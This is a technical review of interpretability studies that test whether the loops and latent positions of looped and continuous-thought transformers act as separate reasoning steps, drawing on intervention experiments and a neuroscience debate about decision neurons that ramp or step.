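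Ouro differs at the end of each loop because its training scores the prediction there, so the state has to be easy to decode into tokens. Wang and Reid traced "Italy" through a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the middle of loop 1, the lens found only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in loop 2 and stayed through loops 3 and 4. But when they used a Jacobian lens to carry the state from loop 2 into loop 3, "Italy" did not appear in the result, even though it was readable on both sides of the boundary. They concluded that each loop decodes its content at the boundary and the next loop rebuilds it.

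Editing the states supports this, with a qualification. When the researchers deleted the direction for one relevant concept in loop 2, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct, so later loops could restore what was missing. When they deleted ten directions, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct, so later loops do depend on what loop 2 passes on. The lens can detect only what crosses the boundary in a consistent, linear form, so the boundary may translate information rather than discard it.

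Ouro's representation of information does change at each loop boundary, but this happens on every input and does not necessarily mark a new inference. The number of loops before an answer appears varies with the problem. When Ouro was asked for the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, "Paris" appeared by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from loop 2, but the full answer stabilized in the middle layers only in loop 4.

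### Following a known path

Loops are easier to compare with steps when every intermediate result is known. In Sesodia and colleagues' task, the prompt lists in random order the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes. The model must report which node it reaches after a given number of hops from a given start. Training never rewarded the model for revealing the nodes along the way.

On eight-hop problems, the number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had. With 16 loops of two layers, two of the three models examined made about one hop per loop and finished by loop 12. With eight loops of four layers, the models made roughly one hop per loop, although the first hop took about two loops and a later loop made two hops. With four loops of eight layers, the models made several hops per loop and finished in the last loop.

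A model can also solve the task without this gradual progress. Sesodia and colleagues also trained a 32-layer model without loops. On four-hop problems, only the start node was readable in its first 25 layers, and all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. Sharing weights between loops seems to lead to a more even division of the work.

The number of steps per loop can also vary within one looped model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a model to make eight hops in eight loops. In one run, the decoded prediction advanced mainly one node per loop, and in another mainly two. They then froze the weights of a similar model, ran it until it had an answer, and trained a small linear layer to modify the state before one extra loop. One version of this layer made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and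 another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. The layer processed each token separately, so it could not follow the links itself. The same loop can therefore perform one step or two, depending on the state that enters it.

### Chains of stored facts

*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies chains whose links the model has to recall from its weights. It uses two models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on a made-up network of 200 entities and 10 relations. In everyday terms, a question might be "Ana, teacher, boss, neighbour". If Ana's teacher is Ben, Ben's boss is Cleo and Cleo's neighbour is Dan, the answer is Dan. The question doesn't mention Ben or Cleo, and training scores only the final answer. During training, one model always ran six loops of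 four layers, while the other ran between two and eight loops.

In both models, linear probes could decode the intermediate entities in chain order, first Ben and then Cleo. Each entity could be decoded at the token for the relation that leads to it, so Ben would appear at "teacher" and Cleo at "boss". At the position where the model gives its answer, decoding with the model's own output layer rarely produced an entity from earlier in the chain. A study that applies the logit lens only to the last token, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn, could therefore miss most of such a chain.

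The entities replaced one another gradually. For 1,069 chains, Massoli and colleagues measured how much of the variation between states the fourth and fifth entities each explained, beyond what shuffled labels would explain. The fourth entity's score was 0.05 when the entity first became readable, rose to 0.63 within about one loop, and fell to 0.42 by the end of loop 5. Over the same period, the fifth entity's score rose from 0.003 to 0.40 but never overtook the fourth's.

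If each segment held one entity, the boundary would have to fall somewhere in this long overlap. However, the measurement joined the states at two tokens, one where the fourth entity is readable and one where the fifth is, so some of the overlap may come from each token holding its own entity. Segmenting the tokens separately would help distinguish this from a single state that holds both.

One loop can also cover several hops. On ten-hop chains, the researchers counted how many consecutive entities, starting from the first, were confidently readable after each loop. The count was typically one after the first loop, three after the second, five after the third and eight after the fourth, so each loop after the first added two or three hops.

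### Replacing one entity in the chain

To find out whether the model uses these entities, Massoli and colleagues replaced part of the state at the furthest readable one. They took the replacement from a question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here h is the original state and h_donor is the state from the other question. P keeps only the directions that the probes use to tell entities apart, which span 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. In the example, replacing Ben's component with Eve's should make the model answer with the neighbour of Eve's boss. The model usually did follow the replacement:

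| Edit at the start of | Furthest readable entity | Answer follows the replacement | Same-sized edit in random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop 2 | 1st | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| Loop 3 | 3rd | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| Loop 4 | 5th or 6th | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| Loop 5 | 8th | 88.4% | 20.8% |

The change spread along the chain at about the speed expected from the probes. One loop after edits at loops 2 to 4, the next two entities matched the replacement in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%. The fourth was essentially unaffected. The final answer almost never changed before loop 5, so the edit probably did not simply insert a new answer.

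A control experiment used replacements that carried the same entity but came from a different path. For example, if Finn's coach is also Ben, replacing Ben's component in Ana's question with the one from Finn's should leave the answer unchanged. With edits at loops 2 to 5, the model kept its original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases. When the whole state at that token was replaced, it did so in 98.33% to 99.52% of cases. The rest of the computation depends on which entity the model has reached and hardly at all on how it got there.

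This is the best evidence so far that a looped model computes and uses a sequence of intermediate results. But all the interventions were done on one trained model, and each test included only chains that had reached the typical entity by the loop being edited. For edits at loop 4, that was 51% of the chains. Replacing states worked less consistently in the path-following task. When Sesodia and colleagues copied a state between prompts with different links, only one of five models continued correctly from the copied node along the new links.

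### Training sets the pace

The number of loops per step depends heavily on what training rewards. Massoli and colleagues showed this with the simplest possible step, the recall of one fact. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how well a tuned lens could read facts such as a person's birth city after each loop. The score is

M = log₂ K − cross-entropy in bits

for a fact with K equally likely values. Guessing among 200 cities gives 0 bits, and a perfect reading gives 7.64. The table gives the number of loops before the average score over five kinds of fact reached 95% of its final value:

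| People to remember | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The fractions come from interpolating between loops. Recall was slower when there were more people to remember, and it took nearly twice as long when the number of loops was doubled. This recall would be one step in a written solution, but it can take up most of the loops.

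The delay largely disappeared when the researchers scored the answer after every loop during training and gave each loop its own normalisation before the readout. In all eight pairs of models they compared, the facts were then almost as readable after the first loop as after the last. Ouro's training also scores every loop, which may help explain why Paris appears so early in that model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a simple rule for longer computations. Each item in their input was a way of rearranging four objects, and the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements up to each position. Models solved the positions in order, at a speed close to the minimum that their training required:

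positions solved per loop ≈ input length in training / loops in training

They call this the budget law. Like the path-following results, it implies that a designer can change the apparent number of steps per loop just by changing the number of loops in training. One exception is a task that only required tracking whether a count was odd or even. Models solved at least one position per loop even when they had loops to spare, probably because attention can combine several such simple operations without extra computation.

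The table below compares steps with loops across these studies. The loop count is the number of loops needed before a probe can read the answer for the path-following models, and before the model answers 80% of questions correctly for the stored-fact models. The rows for rearrangements of n items come from the measured speed.

| Task | Loops in training | Steps | Loops needed | Average steps per loop |
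| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path in the prompt (Sesodia and colleagues) | 16 | 8 | 12 or fewer | 0.7 or more |
| Same | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Same | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Stored facts (Massoli and colleagues) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Same | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Same | 2 to 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Same | 2 to 8 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Rearrangements (Zhang and colleagues) | 2n | n | About 2n | 0.5 |
| Same | n | n | About n | 1 |
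| Same | n/2 | n | About n/2 | 2 |
| Same | n/4 | n | About n/4 | 4 |

The fastest model in the table solves four positions in one pass through a block of two layers, so even a single layer does not necessarily correspond to one step.

In the stored-fact rows, the model trained with a varying number of loops is faster, but it had also trained on chains of up to 22 hops, compared with 13 for the other model, so the difference may not come from varying the loops. When Massoli and colleagues retrained both kinds and compared them at 13 hops, the varied-loop models needed at most one fewer loop on short chains and up to one more on the longest. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, the same models solved every length up to 13 in as many loops as the fixed-loop models or one fewer. A model's pace can therefore change between checkpoints.

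Running more loops than in training can let a model solve longer chains. The models trained with exactly six loops could solve 15-hop chains with seven, but more loops didn't help further. Kohli and colleagues found that adding loops eventually reduces a model's confidence in the correct answer. They also found that the KL stopping test often ended these computations too early, and that it worked better to also require a confident prediction before stopping.

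### DiscoLoop feeds a decoded word back

Designers can also try to build the boundary between steps into the model. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from a looped model that often failed on two-hop questions even though its first loop had found the intermediate entity. For a question about the wife of Alice's son, where the son is Bob, the state after loop 1 gave "Bob" a probability of almost 100%. But the cosine similarity between that state and Bob's input embedding was only about 0.3, so the second loop received Bob in an unfamiliar form.

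The researchers replaced about half of this state with the embedding of its top decoded token, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%, from 71.1% on familiar entities and 8.3% on entities that had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. So an intermediate result can be perfectly readable but still hard for the next loop to use.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the architecture. After each loop except the last, it decodes the state h into a probability p_v for every token v and averages the tokens' embeddings W[v]:

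Φ(h) = Σ_v p_v W[v]

next input = h + α × RMSNorm(Φ(h))

The number α sets how strongly the decoded embedding enters the next loop. If the state assigns 90% probability to Bob and 10% to Carol, Φ is 0.9 times Bob's embedding plus 0.1 times Carol's. The hidden state h also passes to the next loop, so the model can carry information that no single word expresses.

On the two-hop task, DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both kinds of entities. Its training history suggests that it learned to divide the hops between loops. Early on, it could answer the two-hop training questions after one loop because it had memorised them. As its accuracy on new questions jumped, its accuracy after one loop collapsed, which means it had come to need the second loop for the second hop.

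The design encourages this division but doesn't guarantee it. Fu and colleagues chose two loops to match the two hops, and the memorising phase shows that the architecture also allows a one-loop answer. When the probabilities are spread over many tokens, Φ is a blend that corresponds to no particular intermediate result. The researchers also trained a 440-million-parameter language model this way, and it averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, modestly above the 49.3 of an ordinary looped model. They did not test whether the language model's loops correspond to reasoning steps.

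LOTUS, another looped model described in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), separates reasoning steps by latent position instead of by loop. Each written step gets its own block of positions, and training requires each block to decode to its step after the last loop. The loops refine all the blocks in parallel, so a researcher would look for the steps across positions.

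## Testing whether a segment does any work

A segment can have clear edges and a readable value and still have no effect on the answer. The value may be a by-product that no later computation uses, or the model may take the same information from the question or another position. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes an extreme case, a version of the language model Qwen3-14B trained to choose chess moves after four latent positions. The states at the four positions had cosine similarities of only 0.31 to 0.64, so a segmentation algorithm could easily place boundaries between them. But the state at any one position was almost the same on every board, with a similarity of about 0.99. When Kshirsagar replaced all four states with one fixed vector, the model made just as many legal moves.

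To find out whether a segment affects the answer, a researcher has to change it, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with a matched control.

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the segment | The answer changes, so the model needs something there, perhaps only the extra position | The answer stays the same, so the segment is unnecessary or the model has another route |
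| Replace it with the matching segment of another problem | The answer changes to the value that the replacement predicts, so the segment carries that value | The answer stays the same, so the model ignores the content or has another copy |
| Reorder segments | The answer changes, so the order or the exact position matters | The answer stays the same, so the segments are interchangeable or unused |
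| Compare with a matched control | The control lacks the pattern, so the pattern may depend on the mechanism in question | The control shows the pattern too, so the mechanism is not needed to produce it |

### Removing latent positions

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues ran the removal test in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 small, with six latent positions, on the ProsQA graph puzzles and on GSM8K arithmetic. They also trained two controls. The "pause" model keeps Coconut's training schedule but replaces the fed-back states with fixed tokens, as in Hao and colleagues' own comparison. The "mixed-schedule" model keeps Coconut's feedback but trains on a different stage of the schedule 30% of the time.

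| Model | Graph puzzles | Without latent positions | Arithmetic | Without latent positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut doesn't need its latent positions to solve the graph puzzles, so even a perfect segmentation of them would not explain how it finds the answers. It does seem to need them for arithmetic, but the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% probably exaggerates how much they contribute, because Coconut was never trained to answer arithmetic questions immediately.

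Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, avoided this problem by training each model to answer immediately, after latent reasoning, or after written reasoning. Their GPT-2 version of Coconut solved 22.4% of arithmetic problems immediately and 22.1% with latent reasoning. Learning all three ways of answering may have weakened its latent reasoning, since a Coconut model they trained separately reached 33.1%. For CODI, latent reasoning raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points with GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 points with Llama 3.2 1B, where Cywinski and colleagues had found a gain of about 5 points.

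Removing a segment can also change how a model solves a problem. The mixed-schedule model improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its latent positions, close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 achieved with written reasoning. Its training had continued to include examples with written steps, so it may have started writing them out. Reading the model's full output after a removal test would show whether this happened.

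A drop in accuracy after removing latent positions doesn't show that a fed-back state carried an intermediate result, because even a position with no useful input gives the network's layers another place to process the question. In the Llama 3.2 1B version of the pause model, arithmetic accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9% when the latent positions were removed, although their inputs were identical on every problem.

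A gentler test is to end latent reasoning early. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recorded how many latent positions a model needed before its answer stopped changing. On arithmetic, GPT-2 Coconut needed 69% of its six positions on average and CODI needed 54%, while a model with written reasoning needed 99% of its steps. On ProsQA, Coconut needed none and CODI needed 4%. The Llama version of Coconut needed 23% of its positions on arithmetic, so a boundary near the end of its trajectory would often come after the answer had stopped changing.

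### Which positions matter

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set the state at one latent position at a time to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. In several Coconut and CODI models, the answer changed on 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic problems, but mostly on fewer than 10% of commonsense questions. The effect varied by position and often peaked at a middle one. These counts include wrong answers that became right, so they measure a position's influence on the answer rather than its usefulness.

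An all-zero state can exaggerate the effect because the model never receives one in normal use. Kshirsagar's chess experiment shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the share of legal moves on 100 boards, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Content of the four latent positions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original states | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
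| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model did equally well with random states, although zeroing alone would have suggested that the states were essential. Li and colleagues checked for this problem with six kinds of replacement on a CODI model, including averages and added noise. The same positions tended to matter most across replacements, but the weaker replacements changed fewer answers, so the ranking of positions is more reliable than the percentage of answers changed.

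The chess result doesn't show that latent states in general are empty. It comes from a single training run, and the model chose the same move as the chess engine Stockfish only 9% to 10% of the time, so it may have done little reasoning about the board. Kshirsagar reports that on problems a mathematics model called Switch had previously solved using its latent states, accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points when random vectors of the same size replaced those states, so their content seems to matter more in Switch than in the chess model.

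Li and colleagues also measured how one latent position affects later ones. They zeroed position t, then forced the model to answer at a later position s and compared its probabilities with those from a normal run:

W_{t,s} = average of KL(p_s normal ‖ p_s after zeroing t)

The average runs over problems and over the tokens of the correct answer. In models that write out their arithmetic reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. In latent models, much more of the influence skipped positions, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early position to the last one. A segment may therefore depend mostly on a distant segment. The measure can miss connections, because it detects a change at position s only if that change affects the answer the model would give at s.

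### Early lean and later commitment

The point at which a model seems to choose its answer depends on how researchers read the state. Li and colleagues sampled several runs for each question in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and kept the questions on which different runs gave different answers. At each latent position they computed

min(probability of yes, probability of no)

which is 0.5 when the two are balanced and close to 0 when one dominates. The model's own answer probabilities gave low scores from the start, so its output leaned strongly toward one answer early on. A separate probe of the hidden states gave higher scores, which dropped at the last position. Li and colleagues conclude that the output becomes biased early while the state keeps both options available until late.

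If the probe's high scores mean that the model is still undecided, segmenting the output probabilities would place the decision much earlier than segmenting the states. But a probe that cannot tell the two answers apart also gives each a probability near 50%, so the high scores may reflect a weak probe. Replacing the state at each position with one from a run that ended in the other answer would test this more directly. If replacing the state at a late position reversed the answer, the model would not have fully committed by then.

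### Replacing a segment

Replacing a segment with one from another problem keeps the number of positions the same and gives the model a familiar kind of state. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) exchanged latent states between multiple-choice exam questions in four Coconut-style models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, whereas exchanging written reasoning lowered it by 19 to 50 points. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed after the latent exchange, so the states had some influence. However, the models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles and may never have learned to use it for exam questions.

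Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, moved whole latent sequences between problems. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning. They are still more optimistic, and describe the result as the transfer of a reasoning plan. They also report that 48.3% of the latent transfers shifted the model toward the other problem's answer. If this is the share of cases in which that answer became more likely, chance alone would produce about half.

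Chang and colleagues also call early latent positions "causal hubs". Removing every position changed 10.7% of answers and keeping only the first changed 8.7%, so the first position made little difference in this test. Small edits to an early state gave stronger evidence. Rotating the state in a direction that supported the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. These edits show that an early state can affect the answer, but the researchers picked the directions for their effect. To show that early positions are hubs, they would need to find that the same edits have less effect at later positions.

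Replacement has worked much better when researchers knew which intermediate value to replace. In Liang and Pan's two-step arithmetic task, for example, replacing the state at the first latent position with the state from another problem usually produced that problem's answer. Replacing entities in a looped model gave similarly clear results. A precise prediction makes the test more convincing because random damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer.

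### A graded measure of influence

Aswal and colleagues measured influence on a scale instead of classifying each state as used or unused. They patched a state from one problem (the clean run) into a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run) and measured how far this restored the clean output:

influence = 1 − KL(clean ‖ patched) / KL(clean ‖ corrupted)

An influence score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means it increased the divergence. If patching reduces the divergence from 2.0 to 0.5, the influence score is 0.75.

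On the graph puzzles, patching the latent states restored none of the output, while patching the question's tokens restored much of it. On arithmetic, patching one latent position at a time had a small effect in the GPT-2 models. Patching all the positions together had a large effect in Coconut and CODI, even though the question still came from the partner problem. Testing only single positions would have missed most of this effect.

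Redundancy is one reason why single-position tests can fail. Suppose that two latent positions both hold the 12 in the pen problem and the model can use either one:

| State removed | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| First copy | 7 |
| Second copy | 7 |
| Both copies | Wrong |

If a model holds the same information in two hidden states, removing one copy at a time would suggest that neither matters. The backup could also be a different computation that takes over only when the main one fails. Restoring a state in a corrupted run can reveal a copy that is sufficient but not necessary, but it can miss a state that may be useless without another. Researchers should both remove and restore states, and test plausible groups of positions as well as single ones.

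In the Llama version of Coconut, removing the latent positions cut arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but restoring all the latent states in a corrupted run had almost no effect. The model seems to need the positions but store little information specific to the problem in them.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for influential directions within each state. They calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes in the state and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. If B contains these directions as columns, the intervention is

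h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

Setting α = 0 removes the sensitive component, and setting α = 2 doubles it. On arithmetic, removing this component lowered accuracy in all four GPT-2 models, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that a small part of the state has most of the influence.

On the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive component did no harm, but strongly amplifying it in the Coconut and pause models changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that the states retain some influence even when the model can do without them. However, they amplified the component to as much as 100 times its normal size, and they used the same number of random directions without matching the size of the resulting change. The result shows that these directions can affect the answer, but not that they normally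 do.

Measuring how much the latent states change from one position to the next is not a reliable substitute for these tests. In GPT-2 Coconut, the states barely changed on graph puzzles, where they had little influence, and they changed much more on arithmetic. But in the Llama version, the states were nearly static on arithmetic too, even though removing the latent positions hurt performance considerably.

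### Reordering segments

Reordering tests whether the order of the vectors matters as well as their contents. In a continuous-thought model, a researcher could swap the vectors at the second and fourth latent positions and let the model recompute everything after the first change. If the fourth vector holds a result that depends on the second, this should disrupt the computation more than swapping two vectors within the same segment.

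The exchange also gives each vector an unfamiliar position, which can cause errors even when the order of the reasoning doesn't matter. Exchanging pairs that are equally far apart, some within a segment and some across a boundary, would help control for this. If the answer doesn't change, the segments may hold independent results that the model can use in any order, or the model may ignore both segments. The replacement test can distinguish these cases.

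One chess condition tested whether the order of the states matters. It used the same fixed average vector at all four positions, which removed any difference between the first state and the last. This did not affect the share of legal moves, so the model didn't need the original order to play legally.

In a recurrent-depth model, every loop applies the same weights, so reordering the loops changes nothing. A researcher can move states between loops, but copying the state from loop 10 into loop 5 may just skip the loops in between.

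### Comparing with matched controls

A matched control tests whether a pattern depends on the mechanism thought to cause it. Aswal and colleagues first reproduced Coconut's search-like pattern, in which probability spreads over several categories and then concentrates on fewer.

The pause model showed the same search-like pattern without any feedback between latent positions. The mixed-schedule model had the feedback but showed the reverse pattern: the probability of the correct categories started high and fell at greater depths. The search-like pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule, not the feedback. The evidence covers only the first few links of a path, because only 26 puzzles had enough candidates at depth five, and only three did at depth six.

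The controls also weaken the evidence that CODI alternates between storing and computing. The researchers decoded each latent position and checked whether it contained an intermediate result from the written solution. Coconut, the mixed-schedule model, and a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning but forced to use latent positions all showed a similar alternation. In the Llama versions, CODI's alternation disappeared.

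Overall, the pause model's latent positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. In every model, the match between a latent position and the written step with the same number fell sharply at later steps.

With the same training schedule, Coconut solved 35.7% of arithmetic problems and the pause model solved 26.4%, so the feedback probably helps. But the readable pattern doesn't explain how it helps. Two models can show the same pattern and use it differently, so researchers should also run the interventions on the control.

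### Finding and verifying a trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a way to recover whole chains of calculations from latent states. Their method works backward from the final step of a reference solution, checking whether the numbers used in each step appear among the top ten decoded tokens at earlier positions. The numbers can also come from the question.

In GPT-2 Coconut, a search found at least one valid solution for 93% of correctly answered problems, or 65% without using numbers from the question. In the other three models, the figures were 65% to 71%, and 8% to 17% without those numbers. A baseline search for five solutions taken from other problems found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. Recovery rates fell as solutions got longer, from 85% with two steps to 20% with five in GPT-2 CODI.

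The second method needs no reference solution. It takes the top decoded number at each position, lists equations that could produce it, and changes the question to see which equation predicts the new number. In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, so the total is 390. One of the latent states in a Llama-based CODI model decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10:

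| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only the first equation passes all three tests. On 460 suitable problems, this method verified a complete trace for 67% of GPT-2 Coconut's correct answers when every step had to pass all three tests, and for 93% when each step had to pass only one. The 67% figure is more trustworthy because the wrong equation in the example also passes one test. Verified traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers, so a monitor could treat the lack of a verified trace as a sign that an answer is unreliable.

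This verification shows that the decoded number depends on the right parts of the question, but not that the answer depends on the decoded number. When the 5 became a 6, the model's state for the combined total decoded to 40 instead of 38, and its answer was 400 instead of 380. The matching errors suggest that the answer depends on the state, but both could come from an earlier mistake. Replacing the state would test this dependence directly.

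### A checklist for one proposed boundary

In the medal problem, the 17 is readable at latent state 2 and the combined total of 39 at state 4, counting from 0. Suppose a researcher proposes a boundary between these two states, where the model stops working out Izzy's medals and starts adding the two totals.

1. **Check the readings on changed questions.** If Ali has 23 medals, the two states should read 18 and 41, and they do. But state 1 already reads 39 on the original question and 41 on the changed one. The model may have computed the total before the 17 became readable, so the proposed boundary is already doubtful.
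2. **Check that latent reasoning matters on similar problems.** End it after each position and see when the answers stop changing. Compare the results with a model that has also learned to answer immediately.
3. **Predict the result of each replacement.** If Izzy had 7 fewer medals than Ali, she would have 15, the total would be 37 and the answer 370. A real handover from the 17 to the 39 predicts these results:

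   | Replacement | Expected answer |
   | --- | --- |
   | 15 for 17, before the boundary | 370 |
   | 15 for 17, after the boundary | 390 |
   | 37 for 39, after the boundary | 370 |
   | 17 from another problem for 17 | 390 |

4. **Test the copies together.** State 1 also holds the total, and changed versions of the question suggest that state 5 holds Izzy's number again. Replace states 2 and 5 together, then states 1 and 4. If only the joint replacements work, the model has several copies and the boundary has no single location.
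5. **Run the test in reverse.** Copy the 17 into a run where Izzy has 7 fewer medals. The answer should change from 370 to 390.
6. **Move the boundary and change the order.** Repeat the replacements one position earlier and later. Then exchange states within and across the proposed segments, keeping the distance between them the same.
7. **Use realistic controls.** Try average states and random vectors of the same size, and treat results from zeros with caution. Repeat the test on a pause model with similar training.
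8. **Repeat it on new problems.** Report how often the answer changes to the predicted value, not just how often it changes. If the replacements work as predicted but their effect fades gradually over several positions, report a transition range instead of a single boundary.

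## Testing whether the trajectory has boundaries at all

A segmentation algorithm can return segments even when the trajectory has no boundaries. PELT splits a steady ramp in two, and a switching model can fit two straight pieces to one smooth curve. Neuroscientists have argued for a decade about the same problem in neurons that are active while a monkey makes a decision. We can use their dispute to choose tests for a looped or continuous-thought model.

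### Do decision neurons ramp or jump?

The dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of monkey cortex involved in planning eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are going, and looks at one of two targets to report its choice. Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of many LIP neurons rise or fall steadily during the decision, and faster when the motion is clearer. Most researchers took these ramps as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence.

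The average would also ramp if each trial contained a single jump at an unpredictable time. To tell the two apart, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons:

- ramping: the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift, which depends on the motion, until it reaches an upper limit
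- stepping: the firing rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time

They compared the models by the deviance information criterion, which balances fit against complexity. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The evidence strongly favoured stepping for 25 neurons and ramping for six. The stepping model also explained 40% of the changes in variance over the trial, while the ramping model did worse than a constant would have.

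### The gradual model was too weak

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model allowed a jump at any time in the trial, while every ramp had to start at the same moment. They estimated that the monkey weighed evidence for only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of a 500- to 1,000-millisecond trial, possibly starting at a different time on each trial. A short ramp with a variable start looks more like a jump at a variable time than like a long ramp with a fixed start.

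They also cited experiments in which the monkey saw a series of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. The neurons' firing rates changed by a graded amount with every shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because more of the neurons would already have jumped, but the effect did not shrink.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, used a simulation to show a second flaw in the original comparison. In the original ramping model, a falling firing rate could drop towards zero, so the model predicted almost no spikes late in the trial, whereas real neurons keep firing at about 10 spikes per second. When they generated artificial data from this model, the comparison correctly chose ramping in all but one dataset. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated firing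 rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although every rate still changed gradually.

In their 2017 reply, *No cause for pause*, Latimer, Huk and Pillow gave the ramping model such a baseline and found that each model was better for roughly half the neurons. They still found stepping better when they used only the early part of each trial. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) also let the firing rate rise by less and less as the underlying signal increased. This version of ramping again accounted for about as many neurons as stepping. But for many of them, the fitted ramp included so much random movement that it was hard to distinguish from a step.

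The share of neurons classified as stepping fell from about three quarters to about half because researchers improved the gradual model, not because they studied different neurons. A discrete model can outperform a gradual one just because the gradual model lacks a feature unrelated to whether activity changes in steps or gradually, such as a resting level above zero.

### Recording many neurons at once

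One neuron's spikes are too sparse to show how its firing rate changes within a trial. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into a weighted sum. On individual trials this signal wandered gradually, and its variance and its correlation over time closely followed the predictions for accumulated noisy evidence. The signal also helped predict the monkey's choice and reaction time.

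The result rules out a jump that most of the neurons make together, but not jumps in single neurons, because jumps at different moments can add up to a gradual signal. Latimer and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2015.

Neighbouring parts of the same system can also behave differently. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded LIP together with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. Averaged across trials, the two areas looked alike, apart from a large burst in the colliculus just before the eye movement. On single trials, LIP drifted while the colliculus fired in bursts that usually ended the decision. Partly silencing the colliculus made the monkeys slower to choose the affected target, as if they needed more evidence for it. Recording only LIP would have shown a smooth trajectory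 and missed the burst that ended it.

The most useful precedent for AI models is a study of rats, *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The rats heard clicks on their left and right and were rewarded for turning to the side with more of them. At first the clicks drove neural activity in the frontal cortex and striatum, but later the activity mostly followed its own dynamics in a different direction. One simplified model with this transition reproduced both ramping and stepping neurons.

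Luo and colleagues then tested the boundary against the rats' behaviour. They estimated when the transition happened on each trial from neural activity alone. If the rat commits to a choice at that moment, only the clicks before it should affect the choice, and this is what they found.

Researchers can run a similar test on a looped model by changing the question partway through its loops. Huginn still gave the new question's answer when Wang and Reid swapped its input as late as loop 12 of 16. By this standard, its answer was not yet fixed at loop 12, although its state had begun to settle much earlier.

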